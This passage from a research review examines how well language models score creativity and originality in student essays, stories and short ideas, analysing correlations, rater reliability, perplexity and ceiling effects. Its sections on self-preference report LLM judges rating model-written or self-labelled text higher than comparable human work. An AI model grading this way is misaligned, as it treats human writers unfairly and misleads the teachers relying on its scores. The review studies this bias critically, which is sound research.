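| Coherence (10) | 8.31 | +1.34 | +0.62 | +1.58 | +0.89 | +0.24 |
| Originality (8) | 7.06 | +0.47 | −0.13 | +0.06 | +0.11 | −0.32 |
| Pertinence (6) | 5.59 | +0.41 | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.41 | −0.25 |
| Feasibility (6) | 5.33 | +0.64 | −0.33 | +0.64 | +0.01 | −0.33 |

The five models were least biased on originality, where their average absolute bias was 0.22 points, or 0.29 times the standard deviation of the human scores. The ratio was 0.57 for feasibility, 0.66 for pertinence and 0.94 for coherence, which all five models scored too high.

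The models inflated coherence scores by the most points, but coherence also had the most room for inflation, since the human average was 1.7 points below the maximum. For pertinence, the human average was only 0.41 points below the maximum, and Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 gave every essay the maximum score of 6.

The rank correlations with human scores show how well each model ordered the essays:

| Model | Originality | Coherence | Feasibility | Pertinence |
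|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.27 | −0.12 | −0.07 | – |
| DeepSeek | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.01 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.17 | – |
| Mistral | 0.15 | −0.06 | – | −0.08 |

A dash means the model gave every essay the same score, so no correlation could be calculated. Claude's 0.27 for originality is the only statistically significant correlation in the table (p = 0.027). It is weak evidence of skill, because about one of 16 correlations will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.48. Still, originality is the only criterion on which all five models have positive correlations, and the table does not support the idea that models do worst on it.

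The human scores limit what anyone can conclude from these figures. At least three-quarters of the essays earned 7 or 8 out of 8 for originality, which the rubric describes as clearly original. A model that gave nearly every essay a 7 would therefore show almost no bias, even if it could not recognize an original idea. The narrow range also left the models few differences to detect. Gaggioli and colleagues could not calculate how well the two raters agreed, because nobody had recorded which rater gave which score.

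Poor agreement among the human raters probably does not fully explain the low correlations on total scores. GPT-4 had the highest correlation, 0.09, and with 67 essays the true value could be as high as 0.32. If a model followed the raters' shared judgment perfectly, its correlation would be as low as 0.32 only if the human totals had a reliability of about 0.10, which would make them mostly noise.

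The models also ranked the essays inconsistently from run to run, although their average totals hardly changed. Kendall's W, a measure of how closely several rankings match, was at most 0.42 across the three runs for any model and criterion. Three unrelated rankings would average about 0.33. Ties can lower W, and these models gave many essays identical scores, so they may have been somewhat more consistent than their W values alone would indicate.

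### How far people agree on creativity

A model can match human scores for creativity only to the extent that the human raters agree with each other about it. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) reports figures for separate criteria. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 Korean argumentative essays, six written by school students and 24 by four models. No model scored the essays. The rubric had 16 criteria and a maximum of 100 points, including 10 for creative content and 10 for creative expression.

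The next table shows the readers' agreement as intraclass correlations.

| Score | One reader | Average of three readers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.605 | 0.821 |
| Organization | 0.621 | 0.831 |
| Expression | 0.492 | 0.744 |
| Content | 0.355 | 0.623 |
| Creative content | 0.185 | 0.405 |
| Creative expression | 0.158 | 0.361 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 0.091 | 0.231 |

The figures for creativity are close to the reliability of about 0.24 for a single teacher in Page's 1967 experiment. The readers also disagreed about which writers were more creative. One gave essays by the model Qwen2 a higher average for creative content than the students' essays (3.33 against 1.67), while the other two gave the students the highest average (6.67 and 5.00).

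The readers agreed more on the total than on creativity partly because the total adds up 16 criteria, so some disagreements cancel. One criterion depends on counting spelling errors, and every reader gave every model essay full marks on it. The model essays also scored 18 points higher than the student essays on average, a difference large enough for all three readers to see. But the readers agreed about as well on organization, which has only two criteria, as on the total.

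The sample was small, and the confidence intervals for both creativity criteria include zero. The readers also guessed who had written each essay while they scored it, so some of their disagreement about creativity may have come from disagreement about authorship.

A much larger dataset seems to contradict these results. In *Representation-to-Creativity (R2C)*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2025) had three trained raters score the creativity of 5,048 essays, 1,800 from ASAP and the rest from a Korean collection. The raters' scores had an average Kendall correlation of 0.827, and at least 0.8 on each of the 11 writing tasks, which Kim and colleagues call very strong.

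The two rubrics measure different things. In the Korean study, creative content was a single yes-or-no judgment worth 10 points or none. Kim and colleagues averaged nine traits, each scored from 1 to 5:

| Concerned mainly with originality | Concerned mainly with other qualities |
|---|---|
| Novelty of ideas and content | Richness of content |
| Originality of structure | Logic of content |
| Originality of expression | Cohesion of structure |
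| Perspective and personality | Accurate and grammatical wording |
| | Fun and persuasiveness |

More than half of this creativity score therefore comes from qualities that an ordinary essay rubric would also reward. For example, one essay in the dataset scored 4.78 out of 5 for creativity. It argues that library censorship violates free speech, that nobody can define "offensive" and that libraries exist to spread ideas. The raters gave it 5 for logic, cohesion and wording, and its lowest scores, both 4, were for novel ideas and original expression. Kim and colleagues do not report how well the raters agreed on the separate traits, so their figure of 0.827 cannot show that people agree about originality.

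Averaging the traits may also have raised agreement, just as totals can agree better than their parts. Suppose a rater's score on each trait has reliability ρ, the raters' shared judgments on any two traits correlate at *c*, and the rest of each score is independent noise. The reliability of an average of *n* traits is then

$$\rho_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\rho\,[1+(n-1)c]}{\rho\,[1+(n-1)c] + 1-\rho}$$

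If *c* = 0.7 and each of nine traits had the reliability of 0.185 that Park and Han found for creative content, the average would have a reliability of 0.60. Averaging alone can therefore turn poor agreement on each trait into fairly good agreement on the overall score, though a halo effect would reduce the gain.

Whether this is enough depends on which statistic the 0.827 is. Kim and colleagues cite Kendall's 1938 paper, which introduced the rank correlation tau. If the figure is tau, it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.96 for normally distributed scores, and each trait would need a reliability of about 0.78 for averaging to reach that. If it is Kendall's W, which researchers often use for three or more raters, it corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.74, and a reliability of 0.30 per trait would be enough.

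Discussion between raters may also explain their high agreement. The raters in the larger study first scored the essays independently, then settled scores by consensus, and averaged them where they still disagreed. Kim and colleagues do not state whether they calculated agreement before or after this step. A correlation of 0.96 would be remarkable for people judging creativity independently, so there is a serious possibility that it reflects discussed scores.

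Park and Han's readers had also talked before scoring these 30 essays, discussing an earlier set and building the rubric together, but they still agreed poorly on creativity. Agreeing on a rubric is evidently not enough. Discussing each essay's score may help more, but the scores would then no longer measure how far independent readers agree.

The yes-or-no scale probably lowered agreement in the Korean study, where only about a fifth of the ratings for creative content were positive. If each reader's impression varied smoothly and the reader said "yes" only above a high threshold, a correlation of about 0.34 between impressions would shrink to 0.185 on the yes-or-no scale. A finer scale would have raised the measured agreement somewhat, but the underlying agreement would still be weak.

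No experiment has varied discussion, rubric and averaging separately. The differences in rubric and averaging are certain and could be large, while the effect of discussion depends on when Kim and colleagues did their calculation. They could settle much of this by publishing each rater's first scores for the novelty of ideas alone.

Experts in literature can disagree just as much. In 2024, eight of them rated 400 short stories, half written by English teachers and half by GPT-4, from 1 to 3 on six aspects of creativity. No story received the same originality score from all eight. But unanimity is a demanding test. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of choosing a story's most common score, all eight would choose it only 6% of the time.

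GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 rated the same stories eight times under different temperature settings, and eight more times in different roles such as editor or journalist. Each model's ratings agreed with one another far more often than the experts' ratings did. But repeated runs of one model are not independent, and a model can give consistent scores without judging the stories well. For example, in its eight roles, GPT-4o gave the top score for elaboration to all 200 of GPT-4's stories, at least two of which broke off mid-sentence.

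Low human agreement also affects comparisons of a model's results across traits. In the Korean study, one reader's scores had a reliability of 0.621 for organization and 0.185 for creative content. If a model's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the readers' shared judgment on both traits, the reliability ceiling would reduce its correlation with one reader to 0.50 for organization and 0.27 for creative content. A researcher who compared only these last two figures would wrongly conclude that the model was especially weak at scoring creativity.

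Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on three essays, one from each of the groups that their method had labeled non-creative, conventional and creative. GPT-4o ranked them in the same order as the human raters but gave each a lower overall score: 1.33 against 1.89, 1.89 against 3.00, and 4.33 against 4.78. Its scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.67 points on the three traits with "novelty" or "originality" in their names, and by 0.89 on logic, cohesion and wording. Three essays are too few to prove much, but this test gives no sign that GPT-4o is especially weak at scoring originality either.

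### Context and nuance are a separate problem

Researchers often mention creativity and nuance together, but an essay can have one without the other. In *Human or AI?*, Khan, Liow and Ang (2025) cite a 2025 comparison by Xiao and colleagues of GPT-4 with human raters of secondary school writing. They report that GPT-4 was generally consistent with the human raters on overall quality but diverged from them on creativity and nuance. Their own test does not score originality, so it bears only on the claim about nuance.

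Khan and colleagues built a grader on GPT-4o for a university design course in Singapore. The students had made posters, called journey maps, that combine text and pictures to show what a person experiences when using a product or service. The grader's scores for ten posters, from 1 to 5, can be compared with those of the course instructor and of teaching assistants:

| Criterion | Same score, GPT-4o and instructor | Kappa, GPT-4o and instructor | Same score, assistants and instructor | Kappa, assistants and instructor |
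|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy and understanding of the user | 20% | −0.03 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Pain points and opportunities | 20% | −0.04 | 30% | 0.00 |
| Visual communication | 50% | 0.24 | 40% | 0.12 |

"Pain points" are the moments when the user has difficulty. GPT-4o did poorly on the two criteria that depend most on understanding the user's situation, but so did the assistants, who had discussed the rubric with faculty members. With only ten posters, one more match would raise the agreement by 10 percentage points. In this form of kappa, a one-point gap also counts the same as a four-point gap.

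The grader gave nearly every poster about 4 for empathy, regardless of the instructor's score. A rater who always gives the same score has a kappa of zero, so the narrow range of scores could account for much of this result. Khan and colleagues suggest that the model responded to surface signs of emotion instead of the student's reasoning about the user. That may be true, but they did not test it. One test would be to give the grader posters with emotional language and no real insight.

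Thirty-three schoolteachers also saw the scores for ten other posters without knowing who had given them. More teachers preferred the human assistants' scores on six posters and GPT-4o's on the other four. That is a smaller gap than one would expect if the model had misunderstood the posters.

Other results from design education are better and show that poor agreement is not inevitable in creative subjects. Huang, Willems and Poon (2025), in *The application of GPT-4 in grading design university students' assignment*, tested GPT-4 on open-ended university assignments. Khan and colleagues, who adapted the study's method, report that it found reliability above 0.7, both between GPT-4 and human raters and between repeated runs.

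A larger test used fourth-graders' writing from South Carolina's 2015–16 arts assessment. Students chose four art terms and wrote a paragraph on how each applied to a given artwork. Human raters scored the answers from 0 to 4, and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o later scored 358 of them with the same rubric. GPT-4o's QWK with the first human rater was 0.49, compared with 0.62 between the two human raters.

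Most of that gap comes from how the model used the scale. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.76, against 1.31 for the first rater, and it never gave a 4. Using the formula that links QWK to correlation, the model's correlation with that rater is about 0.59, almost the same as the 0.62 between the two human raters. On 190 students' drawings, the same calculation gives about 0.55 for the model and 0.62 for the second rater. GPT-4o seems to have ranked the written answers nearly as well as another trained rater would, although it did not give the best ones top marks. The task involved interpretation, but within a fixed vocabulary, and had no separate score for originality.

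Gaggioli and colleagues also conclude that models struggle most with context. They point out that the five models agreed to some extent on coherence and originality (a Kendall's W of 0.29 for both) but hardly at all on pertinence (0.07) and feasibility (0.08), which require knowledge of the course and of practical limits. The figure for pertinence is hard to interpret because three of the five models gave every essay the same top score. These models may have been unable to recognize a weak connection to the theme, or nearly all the projects may have fitted it, as the human average of 5.59 out of 6 suggests.

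Human raters can disagree about nuance even more than about creativity. In Park and Han's study, raters agreed least on natural Korean phrasing, meaning whether a sentence sounds like something a Korean speaker would write. One reader rated all four models above the students on it, and another rated the students above all four models, so a model scoring the same writing could agree with only one of them.

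### What one essay cannot show about originality

How unusual an idea is depends on what other people wrote, whereas a reader can find a contradiction or a spelling mistake from the essay alone. If 25 students in a class of 30 argue that car-free cities reduce pollution, the teacher will notice the one who writes about stress. A model that scores each essay separately may not rate that essay as more original, because city life and stress may often appear together in its training text.

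Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, turn this idea into a measurement. Their program extracts the claims from every essay on a topic and represents each claim as a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings get similar lists. For each claim *k*, it finds the five most similar claims in the collection and calculates

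$$\text{rarity}_k = 1 - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\text{similarity}(k, j)$$

A claim's rarity is one minus its average similarity to the five nearest claims, so an average similarity of 0.96 gives a rarity of 0.04, and 0.71 gives 0.29. An essay's claim rarity is the average over its claims.

Two student essays on car-free cities illustrate the difference. In one, which has a claim rarity of 0.294, the student mentions exercise and relief from traffic stress, and asks how people would get to work in the rain. In the other, which has a claim rarity of 0.038, the student reports that smog fell in Paris and that people in the German district of Vauban are happier without cars. All the students had read the same source texts before writing. A teacher who knows those texts can see which points a student took from them, but a model given only the essay may treat them as the student's own research.

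This method needs a large comparison set to work well. Inoshita and colleagues tested the effect of size on another part of their measure, the rarity of an essay's structure, which they consider the most sensitive to it. They recalculated rarity with smaller samples and compared the rankings with those from the full collection. The rank correlation was only about 0.50 with 30 to 50 essays, but it passed 0.80 at around 300 and 0.90 at around 700. One class may therefore be too small to show what is rare. A teacher's advantage could come more from years of reading answers to similar assignments than from the current pile of essays.

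Inoshita and colleagues report a correlation of −0.67 between claim rarity and a quality score that GPT-4.1-mini gave for coherence and logic. They describe this as a trade-off between quality and originality, but a rare claim is not always a good one, and they did not compare their scores with human ratings of originality. If the trade-off held for student essays, a model that rewards logic would tend to penalize original students.

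The data do not support this reading. The collection contains 1,375 essays by students and 1,000 by models. The model essays had nearly perfect quality scores (0.998 on average, against 0.609 for students) and made very common claims (a rarity of 0.037, against 0.170). If the correlation covers both groups, as seems likely, the difference between them would produce a correlation of about −0.64 even if quality and rarity were unrelated within each group. A trade-off among the student essays would then explain almost none of the correlation.

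The missing comparison set could plausibly explain why models misjudge originality, but none of the studies here tests this hypothesis directly. A direct test would have a model score the same student essays alone, then with unscored essays by classmates, then with the same number of essays on other topics. The hypothesis would gain strong support if classmates' essays improved the model's agreement with averaged human ratings of originality more than the unrelated essays did, and if they improved agreement on grammar less than agreement on originality.

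The study closest to student writing uses short solutions to design problems. Laverghetta and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to rate the originality of these solutions, with and without three example solutions to the same problem. Without examples, the models' ratings correlated at 0.60 and 0.67 with scores based on at least three expert raters. With examples, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.76. The examples made little difference for people with science or engineering degrees, whose correlations were 0.44 without them and 0.47 with them. The people who saw no examples used more comparative language in their explanations, perhaps because they were recalling other solutions.

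This fits the hypothesis but does not establish it, because each example came with its human score. Correlation ignores the level and spread of the ratings, so the models did more than adjust to the scale. They could have learned how common certain solutions were, or what the expert raters liked. The examples did not help the models distinguish the different ways in which an idea can be original. Once the models had seen them, their ratings of uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness became almost interchangeable with their ratings of originality, with correlations of up to 0.99.

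*Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related method, in which a model judges a story against a reference text and matches human judgments better than a baseline. A single reference text gives the model a comparison, but it cannot show which ideas are common in a group. For student essays, the closest evidence is the bioscience study described earlier, in which compression was strongest when the models marked all the essays in one conversation without human marks. That study did not score originality separately, so it cannot settle the question.

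Some evidence goes against the hypothesis. In Laverghetta and colleagues' experiment, models given no examples had no comparison set, yet they followed the expert ratings more closely than individual people did. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), on unusual uses for everyday objects, Qwen3.6-27B came closer to human agreement on originality than on usefulness or surprise. Longer work can be harder to judge. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a model rated most story plots unoriginal. For familiar problems, a model's training text may already contain most of the usual answers and so serve as a comparison set. It is less likely to help with an assignment on a particular course's readings, such as the Italian projects, where the top level for originality required ideas "beyond classroom examples".

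## Creativity in stories and short ideas

Raters can seldom judge creativity on its own in a school essay, because the essay must also be accurate, organized and relevant to the question. This is easier with stories and short ideas. A reader can rate how surprising a story is without checking its evidence, and an idea such as an unusual use for a shoe takes only a few words. Separate originality scores are common for these tasks but rare in research on student essays.

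In an early study, *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) had ten creative writers apply 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to 48 stories by professional authors and models. The models' stories passed a tenth to a third as many tests as the professionals' stories. When models applied the same tests, no model's judgments correlated positively with the experts'. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), lists these models as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, all now several generations old.

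GPT-5, a newer model, did somewhat better on the same stories. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had it predict individual experts' verdicts on five of the tests, given one example verdict from the same expert. The correlation between predictions and verdicts was 0.24. A single expert's yes-or-no verdict is noisy, so even an excellent judge's predictions would correlate with it at well below 1.

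### Two hundred stories and 115 readers

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison. It used 100 short stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum in response to writing prompts. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each wrote 20 more in response to other prompts from the forum. A group of 115 readers, ranging from professors to people with no university education, completed 441 evaluations, or about 2.2 per story. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from late 2024 that had written none of the stories, also rated them. Neither the readers nor Llama 3.3 was told who had written each story.

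The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, model stories | Llama 3.3, human stories | Llama 3.3, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
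| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Llama 3.3 rated the model-written stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. Readers also rated them higher on average on every quality except surprise, but the difference was significant only for authenticity and elaboration. With so few ratings per story, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about a quarter of a point. Tutone and colleagues' conclusion that readers found the two sets largely indistinguishable is therefore a little too strong. The average gap across the 11 qualities was 0.14 points for readers and 0.40 for Llama 3.3, so Llama 3.3 seems to have exaggerated a mild preference that readers shared. The exaggeration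 was greatest for novelty, where the gap was 0.15 points for readers and 0.70 for Llama 3.3.

Translation may have hidden some differences from the readers. About 91% of them were native Italian speakers, and they could read each story in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who chose Italian judged human plots in a model's wording.

### How far Llama 3.3 followed the readers

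The preference for model-written stories is a difference in averages, so it does not show whether Llama 3.3 could tell better human-written stories from worse ones. Tutone and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the number of story pairs that two raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. For the human-written stories, the correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

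The figure for creativity is hard to interpret, partly because disagreement among the readers limits how closely any judge could match their average rating. The study does not report how well the readers agreed, so this limit has to be estimated from an assumed reliability. If one reader's rating were as unreliable as a reader's score for creative content in Park and Han's Korean study (0.185), the average of 2.2 readers would have a reliability of 0.33. A perfect judge would then have an ordinary correlation of 0.58 with that average, which corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.39. If a single reader's reliability were 0.50, the limit on the Kendall correlation would be about 0.62.

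Llama 3.3's own scores also limit the correlation. Its average for creativity was 4.90, so at most about one score in ten was below 5. If it gave ten human stories a 4 and the other 90 a 5, it would have ranked only 900 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Even if readers had ranked those ten stories last, with no ties in their own scores, the Kendall correlation could not exceed √(900/4,950), or about 0.43. Averaging over repeated runs could break some ties and raise this limit, but the correlation of 0.23 still rests on the small number of stories that Llama 3.3 marked down. It is almost no evidence of whether the model could recognize the best ones.

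A ceiling effect is a less likely explanation for the zero correlation on surprise, because Llama 3.3's scores for it varied more. A ceiling also cannot reduce substantial agreement to a correlation of zero unless the readers' ratings were nearly all noise. Given sampling error, the true correlation could be perhaps 0.15, which is still weak.

The design also made some questions difficult for Llama 3.3 to answer. Originality meant how rare a story's approach was compared with other texts on the same topic, but the model saw only one story at a time. Usefulness meant how well the story fitted the original request, but the printed instructions include only the story, not the prompt its author was answering.

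### Does a model mistake detail for originality?

Tutone and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.3 judged creativity by more superficial qualities than readers did. The readers' scores for overall creativity were most closely related to novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. Llama 3.3's scores were most closely related to elaboration and were unrelated to surprise or usefulness. It rated each quality in a new conversation, so its earlier scores could not have influenced later ones.

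This evidence is suggestive, but the same bunching of scores weakens it. Llama 3.3 gave nearly every story a 5 for both creativity and elaboration, so the correlation between the two depends on the few stories it marked down for both, which may simply have been thin or unfinished.

Shorter texts allow a more direct test. In J. P. Guilford's Alternate Uses Task, people list as many unusual uses as they can for a common object. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, used 4,813 answers in Italian for "shoe" and "fork". Psychology students gave 1,265 of them, and ChatGPT-4o gave the rest. Two trained raters had scored each answer for originality from 1 to 5 without knowing its source.

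Three automatic scorers then rated the answers. Ocsai is a GPT model further trained on human ratings of such answers, CLAUS is a smaller language model trained in a similar way, and ChatGPT-4o received only the raters' instructions. Each scored the complete answers first and then only their core ideas. For example, the core idea of one model's answer in an earlier study was a "portable Zen garden", while the complete answer also described filling a shoe with sand, adding pebbles and making a rake from toothpicks.

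| Scorer | Full answers, ChatGPT-4o | Full answers, less creative students | Full answers, more creative students | Core ideas, ChatGPT-4o | Core ideas, less creative students | Core ideas, more creative students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 | – | – | – |
| Ocsai | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
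| ChatGPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

All three automatic scorers gave ChatGPT-4o's full answers higher scores than those of both student groups, while the trained raters scored the more creative students highest. When the automatic scorers were given only the core ideas, the more creative students scored higher, although the difference was only marginally significant for Ocsai. ChatGPT-4o's scoring changed the most, with its average score for its own answers falling by 1.43 points.

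The grouping of students exaggerates this result. For each automatic scorer, Domanti and colleagues split the students at the median of that scorer's own ratings, so the "more creative" half consists of students whom the scorer already rated highly. When the two halves are averaged as a rough check, ChatGPT-4o's preference for its own answers still reverses, from 0.77 points in their favor to 0.35 points against them. CLAUS's preference disappears, and Ocsai's only shrinks, from 0.21 to 0.14 points.

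This check may also explain a conflict between two earlier tests of Ocsai that Domanti and colleagues cite. Tang and colleagues found that Ocsai's preference for answers written with ChatGPT's help shrank considerably once they accounted for length. Arora and colleagues found that Ocsai still preferred models' core ideas to students'. But Arora and colleagues did not divide the students by creativity, and part of the preference also remains in the newer data when students are not divided this way.

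Extra detail therefore raised the automatic scores, especially ChatGPT-4o's. It is less certain that this is a mistake, because details can make an idea more original. The trained raters did not score the core ideas, and their scores might also have fallen if they had. They also gave 94% of the answers a 2, which left little room to show any preference.

Models may agree best with readers on elaboration partly because it is easy to count. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026, *CLIN*) counted the different words in each of 200 short Persian literary texts, leaving out common words such as "and". The count had a rank correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of elaboration. On the human-written texts, it followed those ratings significantly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings did.

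### Does a model prefer predictable text?

Researchers measure how predictable a text is to a language model with perplexity. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives them the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on,

$$\text{perplexity} = \frac{1}{\sqrt[N]{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N}}$$

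If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens each time. Less predictable text has higher perplexity, so both fresh metaphors and spelling mistakes raise it.

Tutone and colleagues found that Llama 3.3's scores for all 11 qualities tended to be lower for stories with higher perplexity, meaning wording that is harder to predict. The relationship was moderate for novelty and originality and weak for surprise and creativity. Its direction is unexpected, because surprising stories ought to have higher perplexity.

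Readers also tended to rate less predictable stories lower, but only weakly, with perplexity correlating at −0.23 with effectiveness and −0.21 with elaboration. Llama 3.3 gave the model-written stories higher scores than the human ones, so any difference in perplexity between the two sets would produce a correlation when they are combined. The correlation was still negative among the human stories alone, and very weakly positive among the model-written stories, though those scores hardly varied. Predictability may therefore have influenced Llama 3.3, but clumsy or faulty writing is also less predictable, so lower scores for such writing would produce the same pattern.

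Studies of other kinds of text suggest that predictability explains only part of what models prefer. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that nearly all the models tested favored low-perplexity (more predictable) responses, whether or not they had written them. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a model's preference between two answers correlated with their difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

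Perplexity is also an unreliable sign of creativity. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* compares film and story plots by people with plots by models. Average perplexity was 7.03 for the human plots and 7.36 for the models', with standard deviations of about 4, so perplexity could not distinguish the two sets. On the Persian texts, by contrast, a measure that multiplied perplexity by a text's distance in meaning from others on its topic correlated at 0.45 with human ratings of originality. Those texts were usually a single sentence, and in a longer story unpredictability may come from many things besides original ideas.

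### Does a model prefer prose like its own?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score model-written text above human-written text that readers consider similar in quality. Some researchers use the term more narrowly, for a model's tendency to favor its own output over other models' output. Tutone and colleagues call Llama 3.3's behavior self-preference, but only the broader meaning fits, because Llama 3.3 wrote none of the stories. It may have favored a style that many models share.

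One way to test the role of style is to have models choose the ingredients of a story without writing it, as in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten models received the same list of 200 one-sentence ingredients, such as a character or an event, and each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

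Seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average score than the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other model also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the harshness of each judge, and left out two models that hardly distinguished between selections. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. For originality, it was slightly negative, at −0.13.

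Authorship labels clearly affected the scores. Chae and colleagues showed the models selections that the models had previously scored almost equally. Selections labeled "your own" in the instructions received an average score of about 4.9, while those attributed to another language model averaged about 4.5. The true source made almost no difference. Labels cannot explain Llama 3.3's preference, since those stories were unlabeled, but a school that tells a model who wrote an essay could influence the score.

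Without distinctive prose, the models showed no general preference for their own choices. This is consistent with style causing self-preference, but the experiment compared models only with each other and did not add the prose back to see whether the preference returned.

Evidence of self-preference in written text is mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges preferred story feedback from smaller models in their own family slightly more often than judges from other families did, by 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 points for Llama. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference remained even when judges compared their own outputs with others they found equally predictable, so predictability alone does not explain it. The effect was clear for code but nearly absent for health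 advice.

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* reports a direct counterexample, in which a model gave human plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and model-written plots 2.02. Many of the human plots summarized films, so they were probably better than stories by hobbyists on Reddit. Any preference the model had for model-written prose was too weak to hide the difference. However, the judging method gave consistent results across three runs only 40% of the time.

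An experiment with Tutone and colleagues' stories could separate the effect of style from that of ideas. A model could rewrite the human-written stories sentence by sentence without changing any events, and new readers and Llama 3.3 could score both versions. If Llama 3.3 scored the rewritten versions higher but the readers did not, the cause would be Llama 3.3's preference for the rewritten prose.

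### Where models do follow human judgments

Scorers trained on human ratings of short ideas give the best results. *Assessing Creativity Across Multi-Step Intervention Using Generative AI Models* (Hadas and Hershkovitz, 2025) describes one such scorer, Ocsai. Its developers wrote a one-line question asking how original a given use for an object is, from 1 to 5, and trained a GPT model to reproduce human ratings of thousands of answers. For a newspaper, Ocsai gives "eye cover" a 3 and "to hit the flies" a 2.5.

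Ocsai's scores have correlated with human ratings at up to 0.81. Older programs, which measured only how far an answer's meaning was from the object's, reached 0.12 to 0.26. Hadas and Hershkovitz used Ocsai to track the originality of 157 ninth-graders' answers over repeated practice sessions. Human raters would have needed a great deal of time to score those answers.

In the Italian data, the correlation between Ocsai's average scores and the trained raters' was lower than 0.81, at 0.59 for the students' answers and only 0.28 when ChatGPT-4o's answers were included. The raters used only a narrow part of the scale, which would have lowered both correlations. Still, a scorer that works well on people's answers may need to be checked again when some of the answers come from models.

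Models without such training can also agree fairly well with human raters. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. The average rating of six models correlated at 0.50 with the average of three trained raters. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) to 0.52 (GPT-4.1 mini).

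Lyu and colleagues asked the six models which standards matter for creativity, and novelty was central in every answer. This is evidence against the claim that models generally confuse creativity with detail, though the standards a model lists may differ from what influences its scores.

In the science and engineering problems described earlier, models followed expert ratings of originality more closely than individual people did. Laverghetta and colleagues also found that, without example solutions, GPT-4o mini's originality scores depended mostly on whether a solution was uncommon and far from everyday ideas, and less on whether it was clever. People who had seen examples linked originality more closely to cleverness, and less closely to distance from everyday ideas, than people who hadn't. A model may therefore undervalue a familiar idea with an ingenious twist. GPT-4o mini also gave most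 solutions a 2 and rarely gave a 5, whereas Llama 3.3 scored stories generously, so neither pattern holds for all models.

Models can also recognize some subtle qualities of stories. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model and human readers labeled 100 stories for features including genre, style and tone. On those three features, the model matched the readers' combined judgment slightly more often than the readers matched one another. Identifying a story's tone is easier than judging whether it is effective, but the survey mentioned above describes a 2024 study of psychological depth in which models agreed with people most on empathy, with a correlation of 0.68.

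### Two studies of Persian literary texts

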